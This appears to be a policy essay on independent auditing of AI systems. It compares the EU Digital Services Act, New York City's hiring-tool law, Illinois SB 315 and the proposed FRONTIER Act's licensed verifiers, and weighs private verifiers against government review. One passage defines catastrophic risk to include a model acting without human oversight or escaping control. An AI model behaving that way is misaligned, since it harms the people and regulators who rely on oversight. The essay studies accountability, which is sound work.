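| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance | Publication of a summary, whatever the result |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (proposed) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Publication with redactions, and possible fines for departing from the framework |
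| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment (proposed) | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A written response within 14 days, and a possible emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

Every law in the table lets the auditee or its supplier choose the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings under that arrangement, so the other requirements in each law matter a lot.

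### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as handling reports of illegal content and reducing the risks that recommender systems create. The audit firm must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It can audit the same company for at most ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

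A supplementary EU regulation sets out how auditors must do the work. They must reach "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. For each of the company's duties, they give a conclusion on compliance that is positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If auditors can't reach a conclusion, they must explain why.

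*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) would not count these as third-party audits, because it reserves that term for auditors without a contract with the developer. It classifies hired firms as second-party auditors and describes a risk of "audit washing" to please clients. It also cites the concern about audit capture, in which platforms could use their market power against auditors. A platform with billions in revenue is a valuable client, and only a few firms are big enough to audit one.

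Large accounting firms wrote most of the first reports, which came out in late November 2024. Several platforms got a negative overall opinion. This is mildly encouraging, because it shows that hired auditors will criticise their clients in public when the law requires a verdict on every duty. But the overall opinion is a poor guide to how serious the problems are, since even a minor failing makes it negative.

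Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That caution is understandable, but it left the public without an opinion on the duties it had most reason to ask about. Auditing is also difficult because the DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to minors, and auditors have no agreed threshold for any of these words.

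A company that gets anything other than a positive opinion must adopt a report within a month on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but it does its own investigations. Its first fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from an investigation that began in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports, so it doesn't show that the audits have consequences.

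A recommender may also change many times after a yearly report describes it. The DSA partly deals with this by requiring a new risk assessment before a company launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Gradual adaptation without a launch might not trigger a new assessment.

The DSA's best protection against lenient auditors may be that it lets vetted researchers obtain platform data for their own studies. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act gives researchers and civil society no similar access to AI systems. They want to add it, at least for high-risk systems, and to extend the DSA's access to campaigners and investigative journalists. Outsiders with good data could then check the work of hired auditors.

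### The EU code and the White House Accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to test any model that could pose systemic risks and to have qualified outside evaluators test it too. The memo *AI Audits*, which compares the code with American state bills, notes that the code also provides for independent security reviews.

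The code doesn't require an outside evaluation if a company's model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It also excuses a company that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 working days. This second exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, but a company could offer such a short deadline or such poor access that no careful evaluator accepts.

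No law enforces the White House Accord of September 2026, so nobody can sue the companies that signed it for choosing a weak evaluator or ignoring what it finds. An accord like this can still help a company's safety staff argue for an audit that managers have publicly promised, but it's least useful when the company's leaders no longer want the audit.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law allows employers to use an automated tool to select people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

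The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might then lose a discrimination case under other laws. The city relies on publicity to put pressure on employers with low ratios.

Few employers published anything under the law. Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. They could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or has no such tool.

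The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

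An audit law for hospitals would have the same problem, so inspectors would have to look for unaudited systems without waiting for complaints.

### State laws for frontier AI

Illinois has gone further than the EU code by making audits of frontier developers compulsory under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, endorsed the bill. Developers are already experimenting with ways to give auditors the access they need. Google DeepMind staff describe a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which would make it harder to tailor answers to the auditor.

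SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would in its original form have let the state designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a strong reason to look for the most lenient organisation. AB 1405, another California bill from the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol in a public register and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct to the state.

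CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several state bills up to June 2026 and concludes that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. This would help explain why the laws that passed let companies choose their auditors. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislators are considering compulsory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay the auditor. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told the same panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure. His point is reasonable, as the New York law shows.

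### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create two separate audits. Both would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exceed the revenue and spending thresholds in the table.

Each year, the auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising little.

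The largest developers would also have to retain a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. It reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. In the yearly audit, the developer receives the report first and sends the government a redacted copy within 30 days.

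The bill also addresses findings that become outdated. If an IVO decides that an earlier positive finding no longer holds because of new information, new abilities or a material change to the model, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident or to reproduce an IVO's findings. These provisions suit changing software better than the yearly audits in the DSA and the New York law.

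The standard that an IVO applies is less convincing. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a hypothetical model will bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Few people would call that risk acceptable without asking who gets the benefits and who would suffer the damage. An IVO would also need to forecast a product's benefits, and safety evaluators have no special ability to do that.

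The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, acted without human oversight in a way that would be a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaped control. The definition would not cover a hospital triage system built on a frontier model that harmed hundreds of patients one at a time.

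### What happens after a bad finding

A developer that receives an IVO's report has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. A developer that fails to respond, refuses access or misrepresents the facts faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

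The bill's list of punishable violations does not include failing to carry out a recommendation. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when a correction becomes mandatory. A developer can be fined for departing from its own published framework, but that penalty would not apply to a developer that fully follows a framework an IVO finds too weak.

The strongest power applies when an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development or use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order on a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day.

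The government has few options between a written response and an emergency order when a danger is serious but not yet imminent. Even Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers and welcomed the bill, wants officials to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. This lack of options seems to be the bill's most important weakness, because an auditor is most useful when there is still time to fix problems.

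### Where the federal bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. It was still not law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before a new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

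The bill would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The July summary lists the Illinois law, SB 315, as a target, and the Illinois audits might never have started if Congress had passed that version. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That minimum would leave stronger state protections in place.

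Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would have to decide which laws those are. Comparing the federal law with Illinois's would not be simple, because one could be stricter about who needs an audit and the other about what the auditor examines. The Illinois audit requirement depends on revenue alone, whereas the federal one also depends on AI spending.

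Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Voters seem to have given them a mandate to act on AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But none of the three panellists Keith quotes was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

The FRONTIER Act may also have dropped a useful part of the original plan, protection for employees who report problems. The June draft from which the bill came included this protection, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July summary of the bill doesn't mention any, but the sponsors had split their draft into 11 bills and could have put it in another. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that auditors would be worse off without this protection.

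### Accreditation, inspection and loss of licence

A law that requires audits guarantees a market for auditors, including bad ones. Supervisors can check an audit firm before it starts work, inspect its finished audits, or punish it when something goes wrong.

Accreditation is the usual way to check an audit firm before it conducts audits. An official body examines whether the firm has competent staff, sound procedures and protection against conflicts of interest. For AI, the main international accreditation standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It covers firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI by setting policies, assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems.

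A hospital could have an accredited firm certify its management of AI while its triage system still ranked some patients too low. The certificate would mean only that the hospital had a working process for finding and correcting problems, and that process might not have found this one. Schruers wants lawmakers to draw on standards bodies such as ISO for objective ways to document compliance. That would make audits easier to compare, but it might also lead them to focus on procedures, which are often the easiest things to document.

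Accreditation is also weak evidence of how an auditor will behave under pressure from a client. The auditors in Gujarat were certified and still reported false readings.

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Every year the board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors select some completed audits, read the working papers and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm or cancel its registration.

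In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. Inspectors choose many risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. The figure is still high for a profession with detailed standards and decades of experience. A new profession of AI auditors would probably do no better at first, and its failures would go unnoticed without inspections.

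To check an AI audit, an inspector would need the auditor's notes and the version, settings and logs that the auditor examined. The FRONTIER Act requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Those records would let an inspector follow the auditor's reasoning, but the inspector would need a working copy of the model to repeat a test, and the bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep one.

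The bill provides for supervision mainly through the licence. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan was misleading, the IVO loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is when the IVO had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not carry out, which gives an IVO a good reason to put its criticism in writing.

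Disasters alone would rarely reveal a careless IVO. If an IVO has two clients, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, the chance that neither has one in ten years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The IVO would then have a clean record even if its assessments were worthless. The Under Secretary's power to have findings reproduced therefore matters more, and it would work better if officials chose some assessments at random, as in the Gujarat back-checks.

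The threat of revocation also weakens if there are few IVOs. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, the number of large international accounting firms fell from five to four, and regulators have since worried about losing another. An Under Secretary with only two or three IVOs to license might tolerate poor work rather than leave developers without an IVO. Developers don't have to retain an IVO until a year after the government has licensed one with spare capacity. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

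Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to be strict. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury that it caused through wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Firms might refuse the work without some protection, since a single claim could exceed $1 billion. But the immunity reduces what a lenient IVO could lose, while the developer can still replace a strict one when the contract ends. Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs would remove this reason for leniency without exposing them to ruinous claims.

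### Licensed private verifiers or a government agency

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the technology changes faster than a legislature or agency can write rules. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The law would set the goal, the verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government would revoke the licences of verifiers whose work failed. Fathom has spent two years developing this model, so it has a stake in the idea, though not an obvious financial one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* states that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no corporate donations.

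A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that verification could grow into a separate profession, as financial auditing did. Most people who understand frontier AI safety now work for the developers, and a market for verification would give them somewhere else to work. Such a market could also make insurance possible, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for estimating catastrophic risks.

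Competition improves verification only if customers want rigour. The customers here are developers who need a favourable assessment, and they may prefer a verifier that is quick and easy to satisfy. Supporters rely on the licence to correct this, so their case depends on how well verifiers are supervised.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to do the reviews. He says private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological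 or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed the deadline.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June is milder. It provides for voluntary government access for up to 30 days and rules out compulsory licensing.

An agency doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it may know about threats that it can't share with a private firm. But because it works in secret, the public may learn little beyond the fact that a model passed. If the NSA had too few staff to meet the deadline, a model could be released without a review. A review before release also covers only the model as it is then. The bill requires another review after a substantial modification, but an IVO that works with the developer all year is more likely to notice a gradual change.

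Political pressure is another risk. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports compulsory vetting, warns that politicised decisions might even let more dangerous models onto the market. A government that has promised fast growth in AI could press its agency to approve a model, just as a developer could press a verifier. Hartmann and colleagues note that state inspectors lack genuine independence when they audit the state's own systems, which would include a triage system in a public hospital.

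The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes a compromise in which evaluations would be entrusted to institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. It also notes that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

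The two approaches could also work together. The NSA could test for dangers that require classified knowledge, and licensed verifiers could follow a developer's models and safeguards throughout the year. Ideally, the public agency would also assign the verifiers and check a random sample of their work. Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, this oversight would matter more than whether the testers were civil servants.

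### The warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology

CDT, a civil liberties non-profit, warned in September 2026 that audits could end up serving the companies being audited. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) summarises a paper that Bogen, CDT's chief technologist, co-wrote. The paper warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

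OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have made similar proposals. A company could sincerely want outside checks, or prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, so this support doesn't prove regulatory capture. The bill's thresholds also exempt most small developers, which weakens the objection that it would protect large companies from competition. Capture through the choice of auditor is a more serious concern, because the bill would let a few very rich companies choose among a few verifiers.

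CDT's paper also notes that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. In earlier research at the research group Upturn, for example, Bogen helped show that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes. Such a system may affect who hears about a job or a flat without causing an incident that meets the FRONTIER Act's definition. The DSA covers more of these harms, but only on very large platforms, and the New York law covers one kind of bias in one kind of decision.

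Bogen also argues that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. The record of AI audit laws so far supports her. New York required audits but set no standard that a tool had to meet and rarely looked for violations. Audits under the DSA produced negative opinions, but companies can decline a recommendation if they explain why, and the first fine came from a separate investigation.

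The triage system would still need a health regulator with the power to act on an auditor's report before a patient dies. If the auditor found that the system was ranking patients after a single failed oxygen reading, the regulator could order the hospital to restore the three attempts that night and to stop the system from changing that setting until clinicians had reviewed it.
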